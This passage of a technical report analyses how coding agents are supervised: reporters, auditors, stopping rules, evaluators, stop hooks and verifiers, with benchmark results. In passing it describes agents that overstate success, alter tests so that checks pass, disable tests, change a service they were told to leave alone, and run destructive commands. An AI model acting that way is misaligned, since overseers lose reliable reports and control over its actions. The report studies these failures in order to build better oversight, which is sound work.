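In LoopArena's runs with GPT-5.5 as the controller, the reporter's calls cost an average of $2.08 per run, out of a total of $34.68. At GPT-5.5's prices, the same tokens would cost roughly 11 to 25 times as much, or about $23 to $53. Having the controller read the history itself would probably cost less than that, because the reporter resends the history with each tool call, while a controller without tools would read it once per round. Still, one advantage of a separate reporter is that a cheap model can do the reading for an expensive one.

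Shortening the history risks losing something important. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supplying an agent with its own history, using three models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered simulated household tasks, tasks in environments with long descriptions, faults in computer systems and medical diagnosis. A compression method called ACON matched or beat the full history in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. Another method, PACE, keeps more detail about events that it predicts will matter for the next action. In the environments with long descriptions, it scored 25 to 28 percentage points below the full history with all three models. These agents were doing the tasks themselves rather than supervising, but a reporter also has to predict what its reader will need.

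### An auditor that inspects the result

LongHorizon-Harness goes further than LoopArena in separating the controller from the worker's account. In each round, the manager, which acts as the controller, defines one subtask and its completion criteria. A new executor, which acts as the worker, carries out the subtask without seeing earlier executors' conversations. A new auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools and reports to the manager. The harness discards the executor's conversation at the end of the round.

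The auditor receives the executor's short report but not the record of how the executor worked. The report may help the auditor find the relevant files, but the auditor must base its findings on the current state of the files, logs, running processes or screen. It has more authority than LoopArena's reporter because it decides whether the subtask is complete, incomplete or blocked. A separate rating covers integrity, including whether the executor broke any restriction on deleting files. The harness checks for changes during the audit, and if the auditor alters the work, its report can't be used to mark anything complete.

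The manager sees only the task, the audit reports and a structured record it maintains. The record lists requirements, files or other products, and facts, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager needs an audit report without integrity problems to mark an item as completed, so an executor's claim is not enough. In LoopArena, the controller can still see a worker's claim in a quoted turn.

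Ma and colleagues compared the system with the coding agent Claude Code, using Qwen3.7-Plus in both. On WeaveBench, which combines desktop and command-line work, the system passed 80.7% of tasks and Claude Code passed 51.8%. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the system passed 77.2% and Claude Code passed 69.7%. The system did better on Terminal-Bench's software-engineering tasks (83.3% against 70.5%) but worse on its data-science tasks (66.7% against 79.2%). They explain that some tasks depend on hidden thresholds or conventions that an auditor can't see in the environment. If the manager gets such a requirement wrong, the auditor may confirm a wrong answer.

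The paper also reports gains on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of office work on a computer. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 7 of 34 tasks alone and 12 with the system. This is weaker evidence for the audits, because the system could use the command line and the baseline could only operate the screen. Even the fairer comparisons vary the task record, the use of new executors and the audits together, so they don't show how much the audits contributed.

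The audits are the main source of added token use. The auditor used between 19% and 38% of all tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the manager used no more than about 8%. Checking does not always increase a run's total token use, which was 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench but 24% below it on Terminal-Bench.

Luo and colleagues later tested LongHorizon-Harness on their own four benchmarks, where it beat an agent with the full history in 9 of 12 combinations. The gains were most consistent on the household tasks, where its success rate was 2 to 10 points higher. Results were mixed in diagnosis, where an agent progresses by refining uncertain guesses and an auditor has few finished products to inspect. Luo and colleagues were comparing LongHorizon-Harness with their own system, which scored highest throughout, and none of their benchmarks involves work on a code repository. Their results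 nevertheless agree with Ma and colleagues' finding that LongHorizon-Harness works best when someone can check intermediate results.

### A controller that chooses what to read

The meta-reasoning controller chooses for itself which worker outputs to keep in view. The harness stores every output under an identifier. In each round, the controller reads the new outputs and rewrites a short account of the run. It then proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out workers or stops. It can retrieve earlier outputs during these steps, so it can reread a doubtful proof in full without carrying every proof from round to round.

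Dahal and colleagues compared the meta-reasoning controller with one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single model call over the run's full history. On the longest runs, that history passed one million characters, while the meta-reasoning controller's account stayed between thousands and tens of thousands. The difference was much smaller on ProgramBench, where the workers are coding agents that rebuild a program from its documentation and an executable copy.

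The meta-reasoning controller scored higher than the whole-history controller in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark at the largest budgets. On ProgramBench, the average share of hidden tests passed rose from 63.7% to 71.5% with GPT-5.5, and from 65.3% to 67.2% with Claude Opus 4.8. In the GPT-5.5 comparison, the whole-history controller stopped after using only about 18% of its 1,200 model calls, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The meta-reasoning controller also deliberates differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing what to read.

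The controller's deliberation uses model calls that workers could have used. With a budget of 400 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% on ProgramBench as a meta-reasoning controller and 62.7% when given the whole history. Choosing what to read seems to improve results only in longer runs.

The controller reread its own notes more often than the workers' outputs. On two benchmarks, notes retrieved at least once were read an average of 4.4 to 9.8 times, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times for worker outputs. A mistake in a note could therefore influence many later decisions. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such notes need checking. Their system also maintains a written account of the current situation, and a separate model call checks it for contradictions and unsupported statements. Without this check, success on the household tasks fell by up to 15 percentage points.

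### A failure in a turn that nobody cited

Suppose in the configuration task, the worker runs the full test suite at turn E31 and a test of watch mode fails. The worker makes more edits, then runs only the secondary store's tests at E40. They pass, and the worker announces that the feature works. Watch mode is still broken, but the reporter cites E40 and not E31.

A controller that reads only the closing message has no sign of the failure and could discover it only by routinely ordering a full test run.

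LoopArena's controller doesn't see E31 either, but it can tell from the command quoted in E40 that only some of the tests ran, and the original request mentions watch mode. A careful controller would notice the gap and assign a check, which would reproduce the failure. With Qwen3.7-Plus as controller, the average round took about 23 worker turns and cost about $1.20, although a single check should need less. If the controller assigns more work instead, the next reporter rereads the whole history and may cite E31, but if the controller stops, there is no next report.

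The whole-history controller can see E31, so it needs no further test. It still has to notice the failure among hundreds of turns and recognise that the later tests didn't cover it. The history also contains the worker's confident announcement, which may mislead the controller, as such language misled Advani's judges.

In LongHorizon-Harness, neither the manager nor the auditor would see E31. The auditor could still find the fault by examining watch mode, if the manager had included watch mode in the subtask's criteria. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the auditor had five minutes per round, which might be too short for a large test suite. The system also has to run an audit in every round, even when nothing is wrong.

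The meta-reasoning controller could reread the worker's stored output, but it would need a reason to look. If the output contained only the worker's result and omitted the failed test, the controller would have to send another worker to check, as in LoopArena.

The outcome changes if the failure is a past event rather than a fault in the code. Suppose that in E31 the worker ran a Git command that discarded the user's uncommitted changes. The current files may look normal, and every test may pass. An auditor would need some record of the earlier state to notice that anything was missing. The surest evidence is the command itself, which only the worker's history contains.

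A harness could prevent some of these losses without relying on a model to select turns. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the tool calls in their collection for patterns that indicate irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced changes to a shared repository. They found 1,148 matches, about one in every 310 calls. At that rate, a full LoopArena run would contain about one. The harness could add every matching turn to the packet, even if the reporter had not cited it, without lengthening the packet much. This check would miss any destructive command that matched none of the patterns.

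### How developers follow an agent's work

People who supervise coding agents also risk reading too much or too little. Park and colleagues watched such people and developed a framework in which monitoring and reviewing are separate stages. LoopArena's controller can only review, because it sees nothing until the worker hands back control.

Park and colleagues then used the framework to analyse public discussions on Reddit. Developers there said they had to keep the agent's work in line with their intentions, maintain quality beyond completing the task, and understand what the agent had produced. To reduce this effort, some planned more carefully at the start, gave part of the supervision to other agents, or turned repeated guidance into reusable instructions. Handing supervision to another agent can make it harder for developers to keep understanding the work, because they then read an account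 of it instead of the work itself.

Reading the full record instead is hard work, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' user studies found. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise two further studies of developers. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's output. In the other, seventeen developers said in interviews that they mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything.

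A developer can spot-check an agent's work by opening any file that looks suspicious, and the agent can't know in advance which one. LoopArena's controller receives only the turns that the reporter chose, so it can't spot-check the worker's history, however closely it reads them. The harness could provide a spot check by adding a few uncited turns at random. Suppose a round has 23 turns, the reporter cites 5, and the harness adds 3 of the other 18. A single decisive turn among those 18 would have a one-in-six chance of appearing. If the same problem shows up in 6 of the 18, the chance of including at least one of them rises to 73%. Random turns would therefore often reveal a repeated problem but would usually miss a single failed test such as the one in E31.

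## Deciding whether to continue, verify or stop

LoopArena's controller responds to every Evidence Packet by choosing *advance*, *verify* or *stop*, and the harness carries out that choice.

### What each action means

Wang and colleagues define three actions in the controller's prompt. With *advance*, the controller gives the worker a concrete assignment that makes progress on the user's task. With *verify*, it asks the worker to investigate an important uncertainty before the controller commits to a direction or declares the work complete. *Stop* ends the run, and the controller may choose it only when the reported evidence supports the material requirements of the whole task and no important uncertainty remains.

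Advance and verify assignments overlap, since an advance assignment can include tests of the new code and a worker on a verify assignment may write a small temporary test. In practice, a separate verify assignment is useful when its result could change what the controller assigns next. If the worker would have to fix the same function regardless of the result, the separate check only uses up turns.

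In one of LoopArena's single-decision questions, a project was dropping support for old versions of Django. The work was nearly finished, but the test configuration still listed `drf39`, a package that nothing used any more. Two of the four possible instructions would have removed packages the project still needed, and a third was to keep `drf39` and inspect the configuration again. The correct answer was to remove `drf39`, because the packet already showed that it was unused and another inspection would have added little.

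No single action is a safe default. A rule that picked a verify option whenever one was available would answer 28.5% of the 160 questions correctly, and rules that preferred advance or stop would score slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Settling the open issues

Before stopping, the controller must check every item that the latest report lists as open or uncertain against the user's request. If an unresolved item could violate a material requirement, the controller must advance or verify instead. It may not dismiss an item just because its last assignment didn't mention that item. In the configuration example, the controller couldn't stop while the report still listed watch mode as missing, even if the worker had completed its assignment.

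The controller can't wait for an empty list of doubts, because the harness requires some text in that field and a reporter that can't run code will nearly always have a doubt to record. A controller that tried to remove every doubt would continue until the budget ran out. The prompt therefore mentions only material requirements and important uncertainty, and the model has to judge what counts as material or important. For example, a lack of Windows testing matters if the user asked for Windows support, but not if the program runs only on Linux servers.

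This duty covers only the issues that the reporter lists. The prompt sets the same conditions for stopping whether the controller has ten turns left in its budget or five hundred.

### Three reasons to end a run

A supervisor might end a run because the work is complete, because further work is hopeless, or because the worker is doing something harmful or outside the task. Each reason requires different evidence and a different next step.

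| Reason | Evidence needed | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | Support for every material requirement | Submit the work |
| Further work is hopeless | An obstacle the worker can't remove, such as a missing password or contradictory requirements | Save the partial work and tell a person what the worker tried and what blocked it |
| The work is harmful or out of scope | One action that caused damage or broke a restriction | Keep the changes out of the project, preserve the record and alert a person |

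LoopArena's stop action covers only completed work. Even the reason that accompanies it must explain why the evidence supports completion.

This leaves the controller without an accurate response to a task that can't be completed. Wang and colleagues tell the worker to report a blocker and hand back control if it can't carry out an assignment. But when the controller learns of the blocker, it can only keep assigning work and checks until the budget runs out, or break its instructions and declare the task complete. In the no-control condition, where the worker has no controller, it may finish when the task is complete or "genuinely blocked", as long as it gives evidence for the blocker.

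In the benchmark, the missing option wastes money but doesn't change the result, because unfinished work fails the tests either way. With GPT-5.5 as controller, 44 of the 80 full tasks failed in all three attempts. Wang and colleagues do not report the cost of failed runs separately, so the possible saving is unknown. Outside a benchmark, the consequences are worse, because a developer may receive unfinished work that the controller has labelled complete.

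Harmful work needs a faster response. Suppose a user tells the worker to leave a payment service alone, and the worker changes it to make a test pass. The controller can use an advance assignment to have the change undone. This may be enough if the change exists only in the repository, but not if the worker has already sent requests to the live service. The worker would also keep its access while repairing the damage, and the controller may learn of the problem more than twenty turns late.

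It is harder to establish that a controller should give up than that the worker has caused harm. A single quoted command can show that the worker broke a restriction, but repeated failures don't prove that no solution exists. Letting the controller call a person would therefore often be more useful than letting it abandon the run. The person might supply a missing password or drop one of two contradictory requirements so that the worker could continue. However, the controller might call too readily and hand back much of the supervision that the developer wanted to delegate.

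### An illustrative cost model

How sure a controller should be before it stops depends on how harmful its mistakes would be. The following model illustrates this with made-up numbers, where *p* is the probability that the work is complete.

- A wrong stop costs 100, because someone has to find and fix the defect later. A correct stop costs nothing.
- Another round of work costs 20 and repairs any defect, after which the run ends.
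- A check costs 4. It catches 80% of defects and wrongly fails sound work 5% of the time. The controller stops if the check passes and assigns another round of work if it fails.

The expected cost of stopping is 100(1 − *p*), and the cost of advancing is always 20.

The cost of verifying depends on the state of the work. If the work is complete, the controller pays 4 for the check and has a 5% chance of paying another 20 for unnecessary work, which makes 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5. If the work has a defect, the check leads to a repair 80% of the time and to a wrong stop 20% of the time, which makes 4 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. The expected cost is therefore

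5*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 35*p*.

| Probability that the work is complete | Stop | Advance | Verify | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 20 | 26 | Advance |
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 19 | Verify |
| 0.80 | 20 | 20 | 12 | Verify |
| 0.95 | 5 | 20 | 6.75 | Stop |

Verifying has a lower expected loss than advancing when 40 − 35*p* is below 20, which happens above *p* = 0.57. Stopping has a lower expected loss than verifying when 100(1 − *p*) is below 40 − 35*p*, which happens above *p* = 0.92. The controller should therefore advance when *p* is below 0.57, verify when it is between 0.57 and 0.92, and stop when it is above 0.92. If no check were available, the controller should stop when *p* is above 0.8.

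A passed check raises the controller's estimate that the work is correct, but not always enough for it to stop. If a pass raises the estimate from 0.8 to 0.95, the controller can stop, but the same pass would raise an estimate of 0.6 only to about 0.88. A second check would then be worth running only if it could catch defects that the first one missed, since rerunning the same test would barely change the estimate.

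### What a misleading report costs

The controller chooses an action based on its own estimate of the probability that the work has no defect, but the expected cost depends on the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. A controller that knows this will verify, at an expected cost of 12. If an overly favourable report raises its estimate to 0.95, it will stop. The true chance of a defect is still 0.2, so the expected cost of stopping is 20, which is 8 more than that of verifying.

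An overly cautious report can do just as much damage. If it lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, the controller assigns another round of work and also loses 20. A report that raises the estimate from 0.8 to 0.9 does no harm in this model, because the controller still verifies.

An overly favourable report does more harm when the work is worse. If the work has a 0.5 probability of being correct but the report suggests 0.95, the controller stops with an expected loss of 50, instead of the 20 it would lose by running another round. Overstated success, the most common type of error in Yang and colleagues' collection, pushes a controller towards stopping too early.

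A check can also mislead the controller if its result doesn't depend on whether the work is complete. Suppose a check passes 90% of the time in either case. The result then gives the controller no information, so its estimate should not change. At an estimate of 0.8, stopping and advancing both cost 20, and running the check first raises the total to 24. At any other estimate, acting on the result means choosing at random between stopping and advancing. The average cost of doing so can't be lower than the cost of the better option, and the check adds its own cost, so the controller always does worse by running it.

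The 225 passing tests in case r6748 were a check of this kind, because they could not show whether the pull request had received the merge. A controller that mistook such tests for the useful check in the model would raise its estimate from 0.8 to 0.95 and stop.

However, a check doesn't have to be especially good to be worth running. At *p* = 0.8, with the same price and false-alarm rate, it is worth running if it catches more than 30% of defects.

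### How the thresholds move

The thresholds depend heavily on the penalty assigned to a wrong stop. That penalty might be 30 if a developer reviews every change anyway, and 1,000 if the system deploys the code automatically.

| Cost of a wrong stop | Advance below | Verify between | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.29 and 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.57 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.99 | 0.99 |

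In the last row, the controller should assign more work even when it estimates a 90% chance that the work is complete. The check misses one defect in five, which is too many when each miss costs 1,000.

The model also assumes that another round repairs any defect. If a round repaired only half of the defects, and the loss from a wrong stop were still 100, the thresholds would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The controller should then stop sooner because it gains less by continuing.

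Letting a controller hand over unfinished work can lower the expected loss and change whether it should try again. Suppose the controller knows the work is incomplete, has enough budget for one more round, and will know whether that round succeeds. The round adds a loss of 20 and has a 0.3 chance of success. If the controller can end the run only by submitting the work as complete, stopping now gives a loss of 100. Trying again gives an expected loss of 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90, so it should try again. Now suppose it can also hand the work to a person with an honest account of the problem, at a loss of 40. Trying once more before handing over gives an expected loss of 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 48, so it should hand over immediately. The new option lowers the expected loss from 90 to 40 and raises the chance of success needed to justify another attempt from 0.2 to 0.5.

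Real controllers don't have such precise numbers. LoopArena asks for a written reason rather than a probability, and another round of work can break correct code. The model is mainly useful for showing which quantities a developer should try to estimate before choosing a stopping rule.

### Claude Code's separate evaluator

Several coding tools have their own stopping rules. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes Claude Code's `/goal` command. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean", and Claude starts working with that as its instruction. Each time Claude would normally return control to the user, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default an Anthropic Haiku model.

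This evaluator returns one of three verdicts. If the condition is *not yet met*, Claude continues, using the evaluator's reason as guidance. If it is *met*, the goal ends. If it is *impossible*, the goal also ends, but the program records a failure and the reason for it. Claude Code therefore has a way to end impossible tasks, which LoopArena lacks.

The verdict "not yet met" doesn't distinguish between advance and verify, because it applies to both an unfinished feature and an untested one. Claude can tell which problem to address only from the evaluator's reason.

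The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what Claude has put into the conversation. Anthropic recommends specifying a measurable end state, how to prove it, and any constraints, such as not modifying other test files. A write-up that Osmani quotes in *Practical Loop Engineering* explains that if the user defines success, Claude doesn't have to decide for itself what is good enough and risk ending the loop too early.

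The main risk is stopping the run when it should continue. The evaluator may accept a confident statement in place of evidence, as Advani's judges often did. Even if it reads the evidence correctly, the condition may be too narrow. In r6748, a condition that required only passing tests would have ended the run before the pull request received the merge. The evaluator may also wrongly return *impossible* if Claude convinces it that a difficult task can't succeed.

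Claude Code postpones the evaluation while a command or secondary agent is still running in the background, so that the verdict doesn't come before the results. If the wait reaches 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts Claude to read the output of the running tasks, keep waiting for those that are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck.

### Stop hooks

A *stop hook* is a check that Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes responding. The `/goal` command is a ready-made stop hook. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes several types that developers can configure. A command hook runs a script, such as a test suite. A prompt hook asks a model for a decision. An agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and run commands before it decides. By default, this agent has a limit of 60 seconds, and it can use up to 50 rounds of tool use. Anthropic still labels agent hooks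 experimental and recommends command hooks for production work.

Unlike the `/goal` evaluator, command and agent hooks can obtain new evidence. For example, a script can run the tests instead of relying on Claude's closing message. But it can still let Claude stop before a defect is fixed if the tests don't cover the defect or Claude has changed them.

A hook can also keep a run going for too long. If a test fails because a server is unavailable, no edit to the code will make it pass, but the hook will keep Claude working each time it tries to stop. Claude Code overrides a hook after eight refusals in a row, but only if Claude makes no tool call in between, so an agent that keeps trying new edits will not trigger this limit.

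Anthropic suggests that a hook script let Claude stop if a flag shows that a stop hook has already made Claude continue. This prevents an endless loop, but the script then checks only Claude's first attempt to finish. A developer who wants later attempts checked too has to accept a greater risk of wasted work.

### Codex's self-audit and its limits

Codex gained its own `/goal` command in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting instruction and the completion criterion. LoopArena's fixed control is modelled on `/goal`.

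Codex has no separate evaluator. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that the working model must check the goal against concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, before marking it complete. In one example, the goal is to reduce an online checkout's delay to below 120 milliseconds while the tests continue to pass. Reducing the delay from 180 to 135 milliseconds does not meet the goal, nor does a faster checkout that fails its tests. If the benchmark can't run, Codex has to report the problem instead of declaring success.

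The rule is strict, but the model that did the work also applies the rule. If it misunderstood a requirement, it will probably make the same mistake in its audit. Codex is therefore more likely to stop wrongly than a system with an independent check of similar quality.

OpenAI also recommends that users tell Codex in advance when to give up, and that Codex then report which approaches it tried, what evidence it gathered, what blocked it and what it needs next. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a third-party reading of the source code by 60ke, describes a separate "blocked" state that the model itself can set.

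Codex can also end a run when it exhausts its *token budget*, a limit on how much text the model may process. It then stops substantive work, summarises the progress and obstacles, and names a useful next step. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget doesn't mean the goal is complete. The limit prevents unlimited spending, but it doesn't depend on how close the work is to completion. It may cut off a run that needs one more edit, or let a hopeless run use the whole budget.

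In Claude Code, the user can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A turn here is everything Claude does before it hands back control, which can include many model responses. The evaluator, which is a model, judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached the limit, whereas LoopArena's harness counts the turns itself.

Both tools also check whether the worker is still using tools. If Codex continues a goal but makes no tool call, it does not automatically start another round. After several responses without tool use, Claude Code returns control to the user but leaves the goal set. These rules catch a worker that keeps saying it has finished, but not one that keeps making useless edits.

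### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system that makes similar changes across thousands of software components. Spotify's engineers distinguish three kinds of failure. They consider it a minor annoyance when the agent produces no pull request, because someone can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails the automatic tests is more frustrating, because an engineer has to decide whether the half-working code is worth repairing. The engineers worry most about a pull request that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers may miss the fault among thousands of changes.

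This ranking of the three failures by severity favours a cautious stopping rule, and Spotify has built one. Before the agent opens a pull request, a stop hook runs programs called *verifiers*, which format, build and test the code. The system selects them automatically. For example, it runs the verifier for Maven, a build tool for Java projects, if it finds Maven's configuration file. The agent can also call the verifiers while it works, but it has no information about what they do internally. If a verifier fails at the end, the system opens no pull request and shows the user an error message. If stopping was a mistake, the result is the least serious of the three failures.

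After the verifiers finish, a language model compares the changes with the original request. Spotify added this judge because some agents did work nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. Unrequested work is one of the reasons for stopping that LoopArena's stop action leaves out. Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected its work in half of those, leaving about one session in eight with an unresolved objection.

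Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, and the rejection rate alone is weak evidence of it. Suppose the judge catches 80% of faulty changes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, a rejection rate of a quarter implies that about 27% of changes are faulty and about 15% of rejections are mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 20% of sound changes, the same rejection rate implies that only about 8% of changes are faulty and 73% of rejections are mistakes. Spotify would have to check a sample of rejected and accepted changes by hand to find out which case is closer to its own.

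| Stopping rule | Who decides | Basis for the decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's `/goal` | A separate small model | The conversation | Stopping on an unsupported claim or a condition that is too narrow |
| Stop hook with a script | A fixed program | The result of a check | Stopping when the tests miss a defect, or continuing when the check can never pass |
| Codex's `/goal` | The working model | Its own audit | Stopping because it overlooks its own mistake |
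| Turn, time or token limit | The harness | A count | Cutting off useful work, or allowing waste until the limit |
| Spotify's verifiers and judge | Fixed programs, then a model | Builds, tests and the changes | Rejecting sound work, or accepting faults that neither tests nor judge detect |

### Intervening before the worker finishes

All of these rules except the limits take effect when the agent tries to finish. SupervisorAgent, described in the anonymous ICLR 2026 submission *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, can intervene after any step. It supervises *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents divide a task.

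Calling a language model after every step would be expensive, so a simple program without a language model first checks whether a step needs attention. It looks for an explicit error, inefficient behaviour such as repeatedly paging through a website, or an excessively long tool result. The supervising model runs only if the program finds one of these. It then receives the overall task, the agent's current task and recent actions, and a summary of the latest step. For suspected inefficiency, it also receives the history of all the agents.

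The type of problem determines what the supervisor may do.

| Trigger | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Error | Correct the tool result, give the agent a hint, or start a separate verification agent |
| Inefficient behaviour | Let the agent continue, or give it a hint |
| Excessively long result | Replace the result with a shorter version |

Letting the agent continue is useful because repetition can be the best available method, for instance when the answer is on a later page. None of SupervisorAgent's actions ends the run, so it complements a stopping rule but can't replace one.

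The researchers added the supervisor to an existing system called Smolagent and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require web searches and other tools. With GPT-4.1, average token use per task fell from about 528,000 to 371,000 (29.68%), and accuracy stayed at 50.91%. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, about 15% of the total. Supervision added less than a minute and a half per task.

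The average did not change, but accuracy fell from 53.49% to 51.16% on GAIA's middle difficulty level and rose from 19.23% to 26.92% on the hardest. Each change reflects only two tasks, so neither shows much about the effect of difficulty.

The shorter tool results produced much of the saving. Without them, token use fell by only 15.96%. Removing error correction instead lowered accuracy to 47.88%, and removing hints for inefficient agents lowered it to 48.48%. These drops amount to five and four tasks out of 165, too few to establish how much each part contributes.

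On 30 GAIA tasks chosen for their high token use, SupervisorAgent halved that use and raised accuracy from 40% to 46.67%. Some of the saving may be due to how the tasks were chosen. If the researchers picked them because the unsupervised runs had been unusually long, a second set of runs would probably have been shorter even without supervision.

Two of the other benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming exercises. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, accuracy on HumanEval changed from 92.07% to 92.68% while token use fell by 23.74%. On MBPP, accuracy fell from 85.68% to 84.43% and token use fell by 6.62%. Neither benchmark resembles hundreds of turns of work in a large repository, where an early correction could save more but a bad one could do more damage.

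SupervisorAgent's triggers limit which problems it can detect. A crash or a repeated action activates the supervisor, but plausible code that does the wrong thing may not. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues' faulty physics scripts, for example, could finish without an error message. If such a script also produced a short result and involved no repeated actions, none of the triggers would apply.

Replacing tool results also causes a problem in any system that uses a reporter, because the reporter relies on tool results being text that no model wrote, and SupervisorAgent replaces them with a model's version. The researchers found that shortening the results too aggressively could harm performance, because details that look like clutter, such as a sign that a page has been cut off, can help an agent decide where to look next. A harness that combined the two designs could give the worker the shortened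 version and keep the original for the reporter to cite.

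## The instruction that goes back to the worker

When a controller chooses to advance or verify, it also has to write the worker's next assignment. The wording matters because the worker can't ask what an assignment means without ending the round.

### The assignment and the user's task

A *bounded assignment* is one piece of work with a stated end, at which the worker hands back control. The *overall task* is the user's original request, which defines success for the whole run. Wang and colleagues let the controller narrow what the worker does next, but do not let it add, remove or settle any requirement of the overall task.

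Suppose a user asks for a program that rejects impossible dates, "such as 31 February". The controller may assign the February case first. It would add a requirement if it also demanded a new date format, and remove one if it told the worker to ignore leap years. If it declared the request satisfied after the February fix, it would be settling a requirement without the necessary evidence about other dates. The controller's prompt includes a warning against treating a request's examples as a complete list.

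The harness reprints the user's request in every assignment after the first, so the worker can compare the assignment with the request. If they conflict, the worker must inspect what it safely can, report the exact conflict and return control rather than guess. It also must not start on other parts of the task, even when the next step seems obvious.

*SCAD* (2026) describes a research agent that limits its worker in a similar way. The worker receives the original question along with its current assignment, but it may not answer that question or work outside the assignment. It starts each assignment without the transcripts of earlier ones, so the assignment has to supply any background it needs. LoopArena's worker, by contrast, remembers its earlier work, including its mistakes.

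### The fields of a Loop Contract

A Loop Contract that continues the run has seven fields besides the action and the reason for it. Wang and colleagues define what each field contains, but the errors in the last column are this report's interpretation.

| Field | Contents | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `goal` | The single result to achieve next | The worker pursues several aims at once |
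| `context` | Background and the limits of the evidence | The worker repeats an investigation or takes a guess for a fact |
| `required_outcomes` | Results or evidence to obtain | The worker does part of the job and reports all of it |
| `prohibited_actions` | What the worker must not do in this round | The worker strays into unrelated changes |
| `completion_condition` | When to hand back | The worker stops early or runs on into the next step |
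| `protected_invariants` | Behaviour that must stay the same | The change achieves the goal but breaks something else |
| `verification_acceptance_condition` | Evidence that would show success | The controller accepts a claim or an irrelevant check |

The harness prints the entries in `prohibited_actions` under the heading "Do not". If a controller put "Run the full test suite" there, the worker would receive the opposite of the intended instruction. The prompt therefore allows only prohibitions in that field.

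The completion condition and the acceptance evidence are easy to confuse. The completion condition might be that the worker has run the tests, whatever the result, while the acceptance evidence is that they pass. If the worker could hand the task back only after a pass, it might use the rest of its budget on a test that can't pass.

In LoopArena, the next reporter and the controller have to judge whether the worker has met the acceptance condition, because no program checks it. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* describes a stricter system, Proof-or-Stop, in which work enters its next stage only when fresh evidence passes a mechanical check. Such a check suits a condition like a passing test better than one like a correct explanation of a bug.

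An assignment can also help keep the work in the right order. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent had to document a spreadsheet's errors before and after repairing it. Claude Code changed the spreadsheet before collecting all the evidence of the original errors, and scored 0.45. LongHorizon-Harness kept the missing evidence on its list of requirements, so the next executor collected it before making the repair, and the harness scored 0.87.

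### How the worker should read the message

The harness turns the contract into a message with headings such as "Do", "Do not" and "Keep unchanged". The worker must treat the controller's account of progress as a summary of reports, because the controller has never seen the repository. The worker may use the summary to decide where to look, but should check important details itself. If a tool result contradicts the summary, the worker follows the tool result and reports the discrepancy.

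The message also includes the number of turns left in the run and a note that the worker need not use them all. According to the message, meeting the completion condition only hands back control and does not complete the overall task.

### How an assumption becomes established

An invented sequence from the configuration task shows how a controller's guess can return to it as apparent evidence:

1. In turn E14, the worker reads the start-up code, which loads the settings. The reporter writes that the program loads its settings at start-up.
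2. The controller writes in the next assignment's context that the program loads its settings *only* at start-up. It asks the worker to keep the secondary store's values in memory.
3. The worker does so and writes in E31, "Since settings load only at start-up, this copy can't go out of date."
4. The next reporter repeats the claim and cites E31.

The controller now has a cited statement that seems to come from the worker's investigation, although the controller added the word "only" and nobody checked it. If watch mode reloads the settings while the program runs, the copy will go out of date, and later assignments may build on the mistake.

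For each of the last three steps, LoopArena has a rule that could interrupt it. In step 2, the controller should state the limits of the evidence in the context field. In step 3, the worker should check a detail this important against the code. In step 4, the reporter should treat the worker's sentence as proof only of what the worker wrote. The controller must apply the same standard when it reads E31, and can assign a check if the quoted tool result doesn't support the claim. However, these rules are only text in prompts, and none requires a model to trace a claim back to its first appearance.

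The message format could do more to separate the controller's guesses from its instructions. The template has a section for the controller's hypothesis, with a note that the worker should check it. But the controller's reply format has no hypothesis field, so the controller has to put any guess under the reasons or the context. The worker's general instructions describe context as a summary of progress, while the message lists "Useful context" as part of the instruction, so a worker could reasonably read a guess there as something to act on.

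Invented requirements are easier to catch than invented facts about the code. The worker, the reporter and the controller all have the user's request and can check a requirement against it. A fact about the code has to be checked against the repository, which the controller can't open.

LongHorizon-Harness deals with this by linking each requirement, file or fact in its task state to the audit evidence behind its current status. In the settings example, a reference to the start-up code would have shown that nobody had examined watch mode.

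### Four instructions about an unused package

LoopArena's question about the unused `drf39` package shows how a plausible instruction can still be wrong. The name stands for version 3.9 of an add-on called Django REST Framework. Projects like this run their tests in several *environments*, each with a different combination of package versions. The controller had four options:

| Option | Instruction | Likely consequence |
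|---|---|---|
| A | Remove a package that a newly supported Django configuration requires | Tests for the new configuration break |
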